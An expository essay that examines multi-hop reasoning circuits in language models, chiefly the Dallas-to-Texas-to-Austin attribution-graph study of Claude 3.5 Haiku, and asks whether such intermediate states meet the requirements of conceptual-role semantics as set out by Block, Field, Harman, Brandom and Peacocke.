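# Multi-hop reasoning circuits in language models as evidence of inferential-role concepts

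## Two-step questions and the inner states of a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Training on a vast body of writing stores a good deal of factual knowledge in the model's numerical weights, so it can complete "The capital of Texas is" with "Austin". Many models can also complete sentences that combine two facts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin".

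A person who did not already know the answer would go from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to its capital. It is harder to tell what the model does, because it could output "Austin" in either of two ways. It may combine two facts that it stores separately. Or it may have seen "Dallas", "state" and "capital" near "Austin" often enough in training to have stored the whole association, in which case it does not use Texas as an intermediate step. Both can happen at once, and Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both in Claude 3.5 Haiku on the same question.

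The difference matters for correcting a model. Suppose Texas moved its capital to Houston, and a developer edited the one stored fact about the state's capital. The correction could carry over to questions about Dallas, El Paso and every other Texan city if the model combines facts, but the old answers would stay in place if it stores the compound facts whole. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues raise this difficulty for current methods of editing models in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024).

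### Inside the network

Claude, GPT and most other well-known language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The largest version of GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and uses vectors of 1,600 numbers. A series of layers then modifies these vectors in sequence. GPT-2's largest version has 48 layers, and Llama 3 70B, a later model from Meta, has 80. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. One run from the input text to that prediction is called a forward pass.

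Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so what the network computes at "Dallas" can reach "is", where the answer has to appear. The MLP works within a single position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, links MLP layers to the retrieval of stored facts and attention to routing.

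That division of labour is only a tendency. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) checked which parts of several models pushed most strongly towards the word the model produced in answer to two-step questions. On questions that Llama 2 13B answered correctly, they found such a push from an MLP layer in 68.5% of cases and from an attention layer in 28.8%. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, the figures were much closer, at 33.2% and 25.5%.

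The vector at each position, as it passes up through the layers, is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel: every layer reads from it and adds its own result to it, and the channel itself computes nothing. If $h_0$ is the starting vector for a token, then, leaving aside some rescaling, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

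$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are the contributions of the two parts of layer $k$. Because layers add and do not overwrite, information persists until some later layer cancels it. An early layer could therefore write something that stands for Texas at the position of "Dallas", and a much later layer could pick it up. But each layer runs only once per forward pass, in a fixed order. A model that needs Texas before it can look up the capital has to find Texas early enough, and the layers that remain must be able to supply the capital.

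To find what stands for Texas in a language model, researchers look for features, which are directions or units in the network's activations that an analysis method isolates and that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a state, a language or a rhyme. A single neuron probably does not stand for Texas, since individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues admit that the notion of a feature is still fuzzy. Barez and colleagues make it stricter by requiring that a feature affect behaviour as well as track its subject matter. Barez and colleagues also use "concept" freely, for any distinct, reusable unit of information that turns up across contexts. Philosophers usually ask for more than that, and labelling a feature "Texas" does not settle whether the model has the concept.

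### Two facts and a bridge

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple $(e, r, e')$ consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Dallas, state, Texas). Yang and colleagues restrict themselves to cases where the object is unique or at least the best-known one, which lets them treat the relation as a function, $r(e) = e'$. This works for "capital of" but not for "city in", since Texas has many cities.

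Two such facts chain together when the object of one is the subject of the other. If $r_1(e_0) = e_1$ and $r_2(e_1) = e_2$, then

$$r_2(r_1(e_0)) = e_2.$$

In the Dallas question $e_0$ is Dallas, $r_1$ takes a city to its state, $e_1$ is Texas, $r_2$ takes a state to its capital and $e_2$ is Austin. Texas is the bridge entity. The question describes it ("the state containing Dallas") without naming it, and the answer does not name it either. The step from Dallas to Texas is the first hop and the step from Texas to Austin the second hop. (Yang and colleagues, like Biran and colleagues, count the entities from 1, so the bridge entity in their papers is $e_2$.)

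The formula describes how the facts fit together, but not how a network computes the answer. As Biran and colleagues observe, a model could treat the whole question as a single relation, "capital of the state containing", and map Dallas directly to Austin. That relation gives the same answer as the two-step composition for every city, so correct answers alone rarely show which one the model used. The exception is when the researcher knows the training text well enough to rule out that the model learned the compound fact directly. A route to the correct answer that does not use the bridge entity is called a shortcut.

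Given room to reason, a model may also write out both steps: "Dallas is in Texas. The capital of Texas is Austin." This is chain-of-thought reasoning, and its mechanism differs from that of taking both steps internally. The model runs again after each new token, with that token added to its input. Once it has written "Texas", the bridge entity is in the input, and only a one-hop question remains.

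Latent two-hop reasoning, by contrast, means combining two facts stored in the model's weights within a forward pass, without writing the intermediate answer. A prompt that states that Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition" and that his mother is Lula, then asks for the mother of the singer of "Superstition", is easier because it supplies both facts. The network must also form an internal representation of the bridge entity and use it. The intermediate state is the activation pattern that researchers take to be this representation, and most of the experimental work consists of finding it and establishing what it does. Yang and colleagues expect that a model often uses several routes at once, some based only on which words tend to occur together, so they look for a latent two-hop route even where it is not the main cause of the answer.

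### Reading a state and changing it

To find Texas in a vector of several thousand numbers, a researcher needs some way of making the vector legible. The simplest is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). Normally the unembedding matrix $W_U$ receives only the vector from the last layer. The logit lens applies it to an earlier one:

$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell.$$

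The result is a ranking of tokens, as if the model had stopped at layer $\ell$. In GPT-2, the early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, perhaps a word of the right part of speech, but by the middle layers the final prediction was often near the top. The method works because each layer adds to a shared stream, which tends to keep the vectors in one coordinate system, though this isn't guaranteed.

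Yang and colleagues used the lens to measure whether a model has identified the bridge entity. They apply the lens to the residual stream at the last token of the description (here, "Dallas") and record the log probability of the first token of the bridge entity's name. If the score for "Texas" goes up when "Dallas" replaces a city in another state, that is some evidence for the first hop. A high score is more interesting because "Texas" is not the correct next word at that point in the sentence. But "Dallas, Texas" is a stock phrase, so the score might only reflect how often "Texas" follows "Dallas".

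Other methods address particular weaknesses of the lens. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations, such as which state a city is in. Patchscopes inserts the vector into an unrelated prompt that gets the model to describe it in words, which helps with names that span several tokens. The Jacobian lens estimates how a small change to the vector would affect the model's output at that position and later ones, averaged over many prompts. It is therefore better suited to intermediate results that the model is not about to output.

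These methods recover information that the rest of the network may not use. Barez and colleagues give the example of leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured a gap between the information that can be decoded from a model and the information the model uses. They took a probe that detects truth and falsehood in the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into features. Then they removed some of these features while the model, instructed to deceive, answered "True" or "False" to factual statements.

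Removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's output flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe-only features had some effect, but a researcher who relied on the probe's weights alone would have badly misjudged which features drove the answers.

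The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could read the count accurately from some positions, although changing them no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, changing the object positions flipped predictions even though probes recovered little about the count.

Finding out what the model uses requires intervening on it. The standard technique is patching, which replaces part of the model's activations during a run with values from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with two landmarks. An experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one part, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved values. The experimenter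 checks whether the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeats the test for the other layers. Since the prompts differ only in the landmark, the parts that change the prediction are those that deal with the landmark, not with English grammar or the fact that the question is about a place.

By the same logic, if the model answers the Dallas question by first representing Texas, then replacing that representation with one of California should change "Austin" to "Sacramento". This kind of intervention is called a swap. Where in the network the swap is made matters, because a vector taken from late in a run on a Californian city may already contain "Sacramento". Inserting that vector would copy over the answer without testing whether the model uses the state as a bridge to it.

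In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) first read and then intervened on the inner states of a small eight-layer transformer, which they had trained from scratch on invented facts. With the logit lens, they located the bridge entity at layer 5, at the position of the first relation. Replacing that vector with random noise reduced performance, so the model had been relying on it. They also replaced it with a vector for the same entity from a run on a different fact. Early in training, this usually made the model answer incorrectly, but later it increasingly answered correctly. To make sure that the answer was not already present at the second relation, they replaced the vector there with one from a question that had a different answer. The model is far simpler than Claude, but because the facts were invented, the researchers knew exactly what it had been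 able to learn.

Patching results can also mislead. Putting corrupted activations into a normal run tests whether a state is necessary for the behaviour, while putting normal activations into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can disagree. Suppose a model can reach "Austin" by either a two-hop route or a shortcut. Disrupting the Texas state would then leave the answer intact, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the state does nothing. Some networks also have backup components that take over when others fail. A positive result is established only for the kinds of prompt the researcher tried, and it shows that a state matters without showing what information it carries. Decoding is needed to identify that information, so the evidence for an intermediate state of Texas must include both patching and decoding.

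If evidence shows that a language model gets from Dallas to Austin by using an internal state that researchers can identify with Texas, is that state a concept of Texas? Conceptual-role semantics holds that the content of a mental state depends on its role in thought, above all in inference. On this view, how the model uses the state is at least the right kind of fact for answering the question.

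## What conceptual-role semantics requires of an inner state

Conceptual-role semantics is a theory of what gives words and thoughts their meaning. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, separates this question from the linguist's work of finding out what particular expressions mean and how they combine. According to the theory, a representation has its meaning because of the role it plays in a thinker's perception, thought and decision-making. On an older view, the meaning of a word is its use among speakers. Conceptual-role semantics extends this idea to symbols inside a brain or a computer, so it can be applied to a pattern of activations.

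Logical words are the easiest case. A thinker's mental symbol AND picks out conjunction if accepting P and accepting Q together lead the thinker to accept P AND Q, and accepting P AND Q leads the thinker to accept P and to accept Q, as Chalmers explains in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*. Scientific terms are another common example. Block points out that "force", "mass" and "momentum" have no definitions in more basic words, so students of Newtonian mechanics learn them together, by solving problems with them.

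"Texas" is neither a logical word nor a piece of scientific theory, so the theory needs an account of ordinary inferences about ordinary things.

### From material inference to causal role

Anyone who understands "Fort Worth is west of Dallas" can infer "Dallas is east of Fort Worth". This is a material inference, which is good because of the meanings of its non-logical words, here "west" and "east". Its form does not make it good, since the inference from "Ann is older than Bob" to "Bob is richer than Ann" has the same form and is bad.

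The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars defended material inference in *Inference and Meaning* (1953). He argued that the step from "It is raining" to "The streets will be wet" does not depend on an unstated premise. A logician might treat such inferences as formal ones with a missing premise. For the inference from "A is west of B" to "B is east of A", the premise would be that whenever one place is west of another, the other is east of it. People also say that the streets would be wet if it were to rain, and Sellars took such statements to express a rule of inference that speakers already accept. He concluded that rules of this kind help to give descriptive words their meaning.

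The steps from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin do not follow from logic either. But they are less obviously a matter of meaning than the step from west to east, because Texas could move its capital without any change in what "Texas" means. Sellars's rain example is also less obviously a matter of meaning, since it depends on how the world works.

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, treats roles as causal. He imagines a thinker whose brain contains sentences in an inner code, which he writes in capitals, such as "FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL". The arrow means "if … then" if the sentence interacts with others in the right way. When FELIX IS A CAT is present, the sentence tends to produce FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. When FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL is present, it tends to prevent FELIX IS A CAT and produce its denial. When the question is whether Felix is an animal,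 it tends to start a search for FELIX IS A CAT. A state's role therefore includes what follows from it, what it rules out, and which questions it helps to answer.

For Block, conceptual role includes only the causal relations that matter to inference, decision-making and similar processes. He compares it to the culinary role of herring, which includes the causes and effects connected with human dining but leaves out others, such as herring's effect of amusing penguins. Two people can therefore mean the same thing even if one takes longer than the other to get from a premise to a conclusion.

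Applying this to the Dallas question is complicated because inferences run from claims to claims, and Texas is not a claim. Block answers that a word's role is what it contributes to the roles of sentences. An intermediate state for Texas would then get its role from what it contributes to claims such as "Dallas is in Texas" and "Austin is the capital of Texas". This assumes that the system's thoughts have parts, as sentences do. Block explicitly assumes this for people, but whether it is true of transformers is an open question.

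### Role as a pattern of probabilities

Hartry Field proposed the most exact version of the theory in 1977. It uses degrees of belief where other versions use all-or-nothing inferences. As Block reports the definition, two sentences share a conceptual role exactly when they are equally probable for the thinker whatever other sentence is taken as given. Write $P(A \mid C)$ for a thinker's confidence in $A$ given $C$. Then $A$ and $B$ share a role for that thinker when

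$$P(A \mid C) = P(B \mid C) \quad \text{for every sentence } C.$$

Suppose a woman knows that Lubbock is in either Texas or Oklahoma, and gives Texas a probability of 0.6. She is 90% confident that Austin is the capital of Texas, whichever state Lubbock is in, and certain that it is not the capital of any other state. She also knows that Texas borders Mexico and Oklahoma does not. She therefore assigns these probabilities to three sentences:

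| Given | "Lubbock is in Texas" | "Texas contains Lubbock" | "Lubbock is in the state whose capital is Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Lubbock's state borders Mexico | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| The capital of Texas is Houston | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

"Lubbock is in Texas" and "Texas contains Lubbock" have the same probability in every row. No other evidence would give them different probabilities for someone who understands "contains", so they share a role. The sentence about Austin has a different role. Before she learns anything new, its probability differs from theirs by only 0.06, which an observer could easily overlook, but the difference is obvious on the supposition that Houston is the capital.

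Field's standard is very strict, because $A$ and $B$ have different roles if even one sentence $C$ separates them. For example, "Lubbock is in the Lone Star State" and "Lubbock is in Texas" have different roles for anyone who could be persuaded that the nickname belongs to Oklahoma.

Gilbert Harman, another leading advocate of conceptual-role semantics, complained that Field's account leaves no room for changing one's mind, since a thinker who only adjusts probabilities never rejects a claim outright. Block disagrees because, for someone who thinks in degrees of belief, a change of degree is a change of mind. His own worry is that updating probabilities can shift confidence among hypotheses a thinker already has but can't supply one that nobody had thought of, and people do reason their way to new hypotheses.

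Field's definition requires conditional probabilities that claims are true, but a language model outputs conditional probabilities that a token comes next in a text. A true sentence may have a low probability of appearing in a text because people rarely write it. To apply Field's definition, a researcher would need a way to derive the model's confidence in a claim from these token probabilities, if the model has any such confidence.

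### Where the theorists disagree

Harman and Block disagree about how far a concept's role extends. Block's roles run from sensory stimulation, through reasoning, to bodily movement, and a separate part of his theory deals with what words refer to. Harman (1987), in *(Nonsolipsistic) conceptual role semantics*, defends a theory with only one part, in which the roles themselves extend into the world. In his view, something is the concept of red partly because it is involved in perceiving red objects, and something is the concept of danger partly because of how it affects action. Block calls Harman's roles "long-armed" and his own "short-armed".

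The philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment shows why Block wants a theory with two parts. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that a different chemical, XYZ, fills its lakes and runs from its taps. A person on Earth and a duplicate on Twin Earth would reason the same way with the word "water", but they would be talking about different substances. If a traveller from Earth landed in a pool of XYZ and radioed home that there was water all around, Putnam says the message would be false. Harman agrees, but to get that result he has to count the traveller's normal surroundings, rather than the present ones, as part of the role. Block suspects that after enough adjustments of this kind, Harman's theory will differ from the two-part version only in wording.

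Patching can reveal much about a short-armed role because it traces causes between a network's input and output words. A long-armed role would also include any connections the network has with Texas itself. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) treat reference as an optional aspect of conceptual role, important for some concepts and not for others.

Theorists also disagree about whether a role consists of the inferences a thinker tends to make or those the thinker ought to make, and Block does not take a side. People commit the gambler's fallacy, and it would be odd if that mistake were part of what they meant by "probability". But an ideal reasoner may be too remote from anyone's psychology. Harman calculated that updating on evidence in Field's way would require a billion conditional probabilities for just thirty evidence propositions. (If each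 can be true or false, there are $2^{30}$ combinations, about 1.07 billion.)

Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas in *Making It Explicit* (1994), explains meaning in terms of norms. He treats an assertion as a move in a social practice. A speaker who says that Dallas is in Texas becomes committed to whatever follows from it, and other people may ask for reasons. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, propose Brandom's theory as a semantics for language models. The theory appeals to them partly because it treats the norms of language as more basic than the contents of minds, so they can stay neutral about whether a model has mental states. They look for norms in the models' interactions with people and in training on human ratings of the models' answers.

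The hardest disagreement is over which inferences determine a concept. Block asks whether two people have the same concept of a tiger if only one of them is ready to infer DANGEROUS from TIGER, and whether the answer would change if they disagreed about inferring ANIMAL instead. He argues that counting only inferences that are true by definition would give "cat" and "dog" the same meaning, unless some words had meanings that did not depend on their roles.

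At one extreme, Rapaport says in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* that an expression's meaning is its role in the complete system of expressions. Christopher Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992) is much more selective. It explains a concept by its possession condition, a statement of what a thinker must be like to have it. For "and", the thinker must find the basic inferences to and from "p and q" "primitively compelling", meaning compelling without being derived from anything else. According to Block's encyclopedia entry, Paul Horwich selects the regularities of use that explain all the others. Block would prefer to give up the search for a sharp boundary and speak of degrees of similarity in meaning along many dimensions.

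On a selective view, having the concept of Texas probably doesn't require knowing its capital. A man who believes the capital is Houston can still think about Texas, because his false belief is about Texas. So for someone like Peacocke, a model's success with the Dallas question matters more because it may reveal a state the model can reason with than because the model gets the capital right. A holist counts the capital as part of the concept's role, along with everything else the thinker would infer.

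### The role of a Texas state

Block's encyclopedia entry represents a word's role under the holistic view as an ordered pair $\langle X, Y \rangle$. Here $X$ is the set of all inferences that end in a sentence containing the word, and $Y$ is the set of all inferences that start from such a sentence. A small part of the pair for "Texas" might look like this.

| Premises that should lead to Texas | Conclusions that should follow from Texas |
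|---|---|
| It is the state that contains Dallas. | Its capital is Austin. |
| It is the state that contains El Paso. | Its most populous city is Houston. |
| It is the state directly south of Oklahoma. | Its postal abbreviation is TX. |
| Its nickname is the Lone Star State. | It borders Mexico. |
| It was an independent republic until it joined the United States in 1845. | It lies west of Louisiana. |
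| It is the state where an assassin shot President Kennedy. | It is the second-largest state by area. |

The entries in the columns are not fixed. "The state whose capital is Austin" could be a premise, and "it contains Dallas" a conclusion. But any premise on the left should connect with any conclusion on the right. For example, someone who hears that a cousin lives in the state where Kennedy was shot can work out that the cousin lives in a state bordering Mexico, even if the two facts have never come up together.

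The Felix example suggests further entries that do not fit neatly into two columns. If a city is in Texas, it is not in California, so an inner state for Texas should count against conclusions that hold only for California. If a city turns out not to be in Texas, the thinker should give up any conclusion that relied on its being there. A question about the capital of a city's state should lead the thinker to work out which state the city is in. In the Dallas prompt, the words "the capital of the state containing" have to trigger that step.

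### Five tests

The five tests below are an interpretation of the philosophers' theories, designed to fit experiments that researchers can carry out. None of the philosophers discussed here devised tests for neural network activations, and they wrote mostly about people and public language, so the claims about who would insist on each test are also interpretation.

If a conceptual role is a causal role in reasoning, a state that causes nothing has no such role. The *mediation test* therefore checks whether the conclusion causally depends on the intermediate state. Suppose a researcher can read "Texas" in the activations, but the model reaches "Austin" by a shortcut that bypasses the Texas state. That state would fail the test for that inference because it did not help produce the conclusion. Block would insist on this test. So would Piantadosi and Hill, who say that one can find out what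 a system means only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not from its architecture or training data. Peacocke's theory also supports the test, because it requires the thinker to find an inference compelling on account of its form, so it matters how the thinker reaches the conclusion. Field's definition does not by itself require mediation, since two systems could have the same conditional probabilities and arrive at them differently, although Block thinks that Field had some causal account in mind. Brandom would not require mediation, because his theory concerns the commitments that speakers take on in public, which they can do whatever goes on inside them.

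Dependence alone does not show that a state contributes anything specific to Texas, since a model might need the state simply to keep the calculation going, whatever the entity. A state passes the stricter *substitution test* if swapping it for another entity's state yields the conclusion that fits the new entity. If California replaces Texas, the answer to the capital question should become "Sacramento", not just something other than "Austin". The test is justified because roles are counterfactual. Block includes in a thought's role the effects it would have had if stimuli or other states had been different, and a swap creates one of those situations. Harman could accept the test for the part of a role that lies inside the system. Brandom also uses substitution, but he replaces one expression with another in a sentence and asks whether the inference is still good, and he would not need to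 operate on activations.

The *many-conclusions test*, based on the right-hand column of the Texas table, is whether the same state is used in many different inferences about its entity. A state that helps to find capitals but has no effect on answers about borders or abbreviations has a much narrower role than a person's concept of Texas. Rapaport would require the fullest form of the test, as would Field, whose definition covers every sentence. Peacocke would not require every conclusion in the column. For "and", the only inferences he requires from a conjunction are the two to its parts, and a possession condition for "Texas" could leave out almost all of the geography. Even a selective theorist who required only two or three conclusions would want the same state to lead to each of them.

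The *many-premises test*, which corresponds to the left-hand column, is whether different descriptions of one entity lead to the same usable state. If "the state containing Dallas" and "the state directly south of Oklahoma" activate two unrelated patterns, each with its own connection to Austin, there may be no single inner state for Texas that could have a role. A holist would want all the premises in the column to lead to the same inner state, and Harman would add perception, such as recognising the outline of Texas on a map.

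This test needs care because a thinker can have two concepts of one thing. "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" are about the same man, but Block says that they differ in internal role, and Lois Lane understands both names. A model that has never learned which state is called the Lone Star State should not go from the nickname to its inner state for Texas. The test is fair only if it uses descriptions that the model links to Texas when asked directly. Even then, Peacocke need not require any particular description, since a person can have the concept of Texas without knowing where Kennedy died.

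A state passes the *new-combination test* if it supports inferences that join facts never combined in training, and if conclusions change when a fact is changed. A thinker who can draw only inferences already encountered can't handle new cases. In Piantadosi and Hill's example, people understand that one pays for a stamp, so when credit cards became a form of payment, they knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. Likewise, a thinker who learns that Texas has moved its capital should give the new capital when asked for the state capital of any Texan city.

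Harman would surely want this test, because he complains that Field leaves out changes of mind. Field's definition also covers changed facts, because $C$ can be any sentence, including "The capital of Texas is Houston". Brandom would hold speakers to the same standard, but he would judge them by what they say and accept, without looking for an inner state. Someone who accepts that the capital has moved to Houston, and still says that Austin is the capital of Dallas's state, has made incompatible commitments. Peacocke would need the test only for inferences that are part of a concept's possession condition, so he could do without it for capitals if knowing the capital is not part of that condition. He would need it for conjunction, since a thinker who found inferences with "and" compelling only for familiar sentences would hardly have grasped the concept.

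### Why one success is weak evidence

A state can pass one of these tests in a single case and still have a role quite unlike that of "Texas". Suppose a swap changes the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The inserted vector may represent California, or it may be more like a key to one entry in a list of capitals, with no connection to California's cities, borders or postal abbreviation. Either would produce "Sacramento", so to tell them apart, a researcher has to test the swap on prompts about something other than capitals.

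Block describes a similar problem with "cat" and "dog", where the inferences he considers are compatible with either meaning. "It borders Mexico" is true of four American states (California, Arizona, New Mexico and Texas), and "It is part of the United States" is true of all fifty. An inference to "Its capital is Austin" leaves only Texas, but it doesn't show that the network represents Texas as anything more than the place whose capital is Austin.

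Larger patterns of inference are harder to explain by shortcuts. The six premises and six conclusions in the Texas table make 36 two-step inferences. A model with a single state for Texas could make all of them with twelve connections, six into the state and six out of it, while a model that relied only on shortcuts would need to store 36 separate associations. Some of those associations may well be in the training text, as the one from Dallas to Austin probably is, so success with that pair is weak evidence about the other 35. The evidence would be much stronger if one intermediate state served most of the 36 inferences and swapping it changed the conclusions to match.

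A single failure is also weak evidence that a concept is missing. People who have the concept of a dog sometimes mistake coyotes for dogs, and many people who can think about Texas would get its capital wrong. If meaning comes in degrees of similarity, as Block suggests, a state that serves thirty of the inferences in the table has a role much closer to an informed person's than a state that serves three. Block does not say how similar two roles must be to count as the same concept, and he admits that he has no criterion of identity.

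## The path from Dallas to Texas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Applying the mediation and substitution tests to the Dallas question requires finding the model's representation of Texas, suppressing it, and then replacing it with the representation of another place. Lindsey and colleagues did all of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method behind the experiments, which produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from a particular prompt to the model's next token.

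### A more readable copy of the network

Because single neurons are hard to interpret, Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers using features that are easier to label. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active at each token.

Each feature belongs to a layer. It reads the residual stream there, and it can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, then the activations $a^\ell$ of that layer's features and the transcoder's estimate $\hat{y}^\ell$ of the MLP output are

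$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^\ell\right), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^k.$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ determines what each feature responds to. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. The decoder matrices $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ turn the active features back into vectors that the rest of the network can use. Training brings $\hat{y}^\ell$ closer to the real MLP output and penalises feature activity, which is why few features are active at once.

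Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model that only roughly approximates the original. The transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. In a separate test on an 18-layer research model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original about half the time, on prompts that left out the easiest predictions.

To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the copy in two ways. They add the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output as an error node. They also hold the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one, at their values from the original model's run. The corrected copy then matches Haiku's activations and output exactly on that prompt, though it may compute them through different steps.

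Both corrections leave gaps in the explanation. An error node feeds into features but has no inputs of its own, so the graph does not explain it. The graph also shows attention moving information from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but it does not explain why the model attended to that word.

### What an edge measures

The nodes of an attribution graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the likely output tokens. With attention fixed, the direct effects of earlier nodes on a later one simply add up. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

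$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(d_s^{\,\ell}\right)^{\top} J_\ell\; e_t.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$ per unit of activation, and $e_t$ is the vector with which the target reads the residual stream. $J_\ell$ represents the residual stream and fixed attention patterns that carry the signal from the source to the target. The sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target.

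A small example, with invented numbers, shows how this works. Suppose a "Dallas" feature in layer 3 has an activation of 4, and a "Texas" feature reads the stream in layer 5 at the same token position, so that $J_\ell$ changes nothing. The vectors have two numbers each. The Dallas feature writes (0.2, 0.1) at layer 3 and (0.1, 0.1) at layer 4, and the Texas feature reads with (1, 2). The two products are

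$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.4 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.3,$$

so $w_{s \to t} = 0.7$ and the edge has a weight of $4 \times 0.7 = 2.8$. If a "state" feature contributes another 0.9 and an error node contributes −0.2, the total input to the Texas feature is 3.5. With a threshold of 0.5 the feature is active, and Dallas accounts for 80% of its input.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes the graph. It estimates each node's influence on the output by multiplying the edge strengths along each path from the node to the output and summing the results. By default, it keeps the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the total influence, which leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges. The calculation ignores whether an edge is positive or negative, so the algorithm can keep a node because it pushes against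 the answer.

Hundreds of nodes may remain. The researchers label them by looking at the texts in which each feature is most active and the tokens it promotes. They then manually group features that play similar roles on the prompt into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

### The graph for the Dallas prompt

In the graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues found a path for each of the two hops. Features for Dallas and, to a lesser extent, "state" activate a group of Texas features. Separately, features for "capital" activate a group the researchers labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capital cities in general. The Texas and "say a capital" groups then jointly raise the probability of "Austin", both directly and through a group of "say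 Austin" features.

Another edge connects the Dallas features directly to "say Austin", a shortcut that operates alongside the two-step path through Texas. A late feature also suppresses "Austin" in contexts where it is the likely next word. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but they are unsure of the features' exact role.

Some of the capital features respond to languages other than English. One is active on the Chinese word for a provincial capital, and another on phrases meaning "capital" in several languages, including Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian. The second hop therefore seems to use something more general than the English word. Other labels involve more judgement. One feature in the "say Austin" group is active on text about landmarks in central Texas, but the researchers included it in the group because its main effect on this prompt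 is to promote "Austin".

The Texas group consists of several features, each active in its own range of Texas-related contexts, such as the state's law and government. Lindsey and colleagues treat them as one unit because they do much the same thing on this prompt. A different prompt about Texas might activate a different selection of features. When Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", they found no single feature that was active on all twelve. The Dallas graph contains a pattern of activity that researchers have grouped under the name "Texas", and they would have to find the pattern again on another prompt.

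The graph also omits what an internal state representing Texas rules out, which Block counts as part of that state's inferential role. Attribution graphs normally include only active features, so if the Texas features suppress the California features, the graph for the Dallas prompt does not show the suppression.

### Suppressing one group at a time

Because the graph describes the corrected copy, Lindsey and colleagues checked the graph against Haiku itself. For one group at a time, they set the features to −2 times their normal activation and measured the effect on the other groups and on the output. They had chosen the labels and groups beforehand, so they could not adjust the groups to suit the results.

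| Group suppressed | Effect on other groups | Most likely outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | All at 100% | Austin 98% |
| Dallas | Texas and "say Austin" fall to 0% | Albany 34%, Sacramento 33% |
| Texas | "Say Austin" falls to 21% | Nothing above 11%; Austin 6% |
| Capital | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" fall to 5% or less | Texas 66% |
| "Say a capital" | "Say Austin" falls to 18% | Texas 76%; Austin 1% |
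| State | All stay at 41% or more | Austin 91% |

Suppressing the Dallas features makes the model output the wrong state capital, because it still has the request for a capital but has lost the information about which state. When the "capital" features are suppressed instead, the Texas features stay largely active and the most likely output is "Texas". This second result helps to answer the objection that the Texas features might just be an early form of the answer "Austin". If they were, "Austin" should remain the most likely output.

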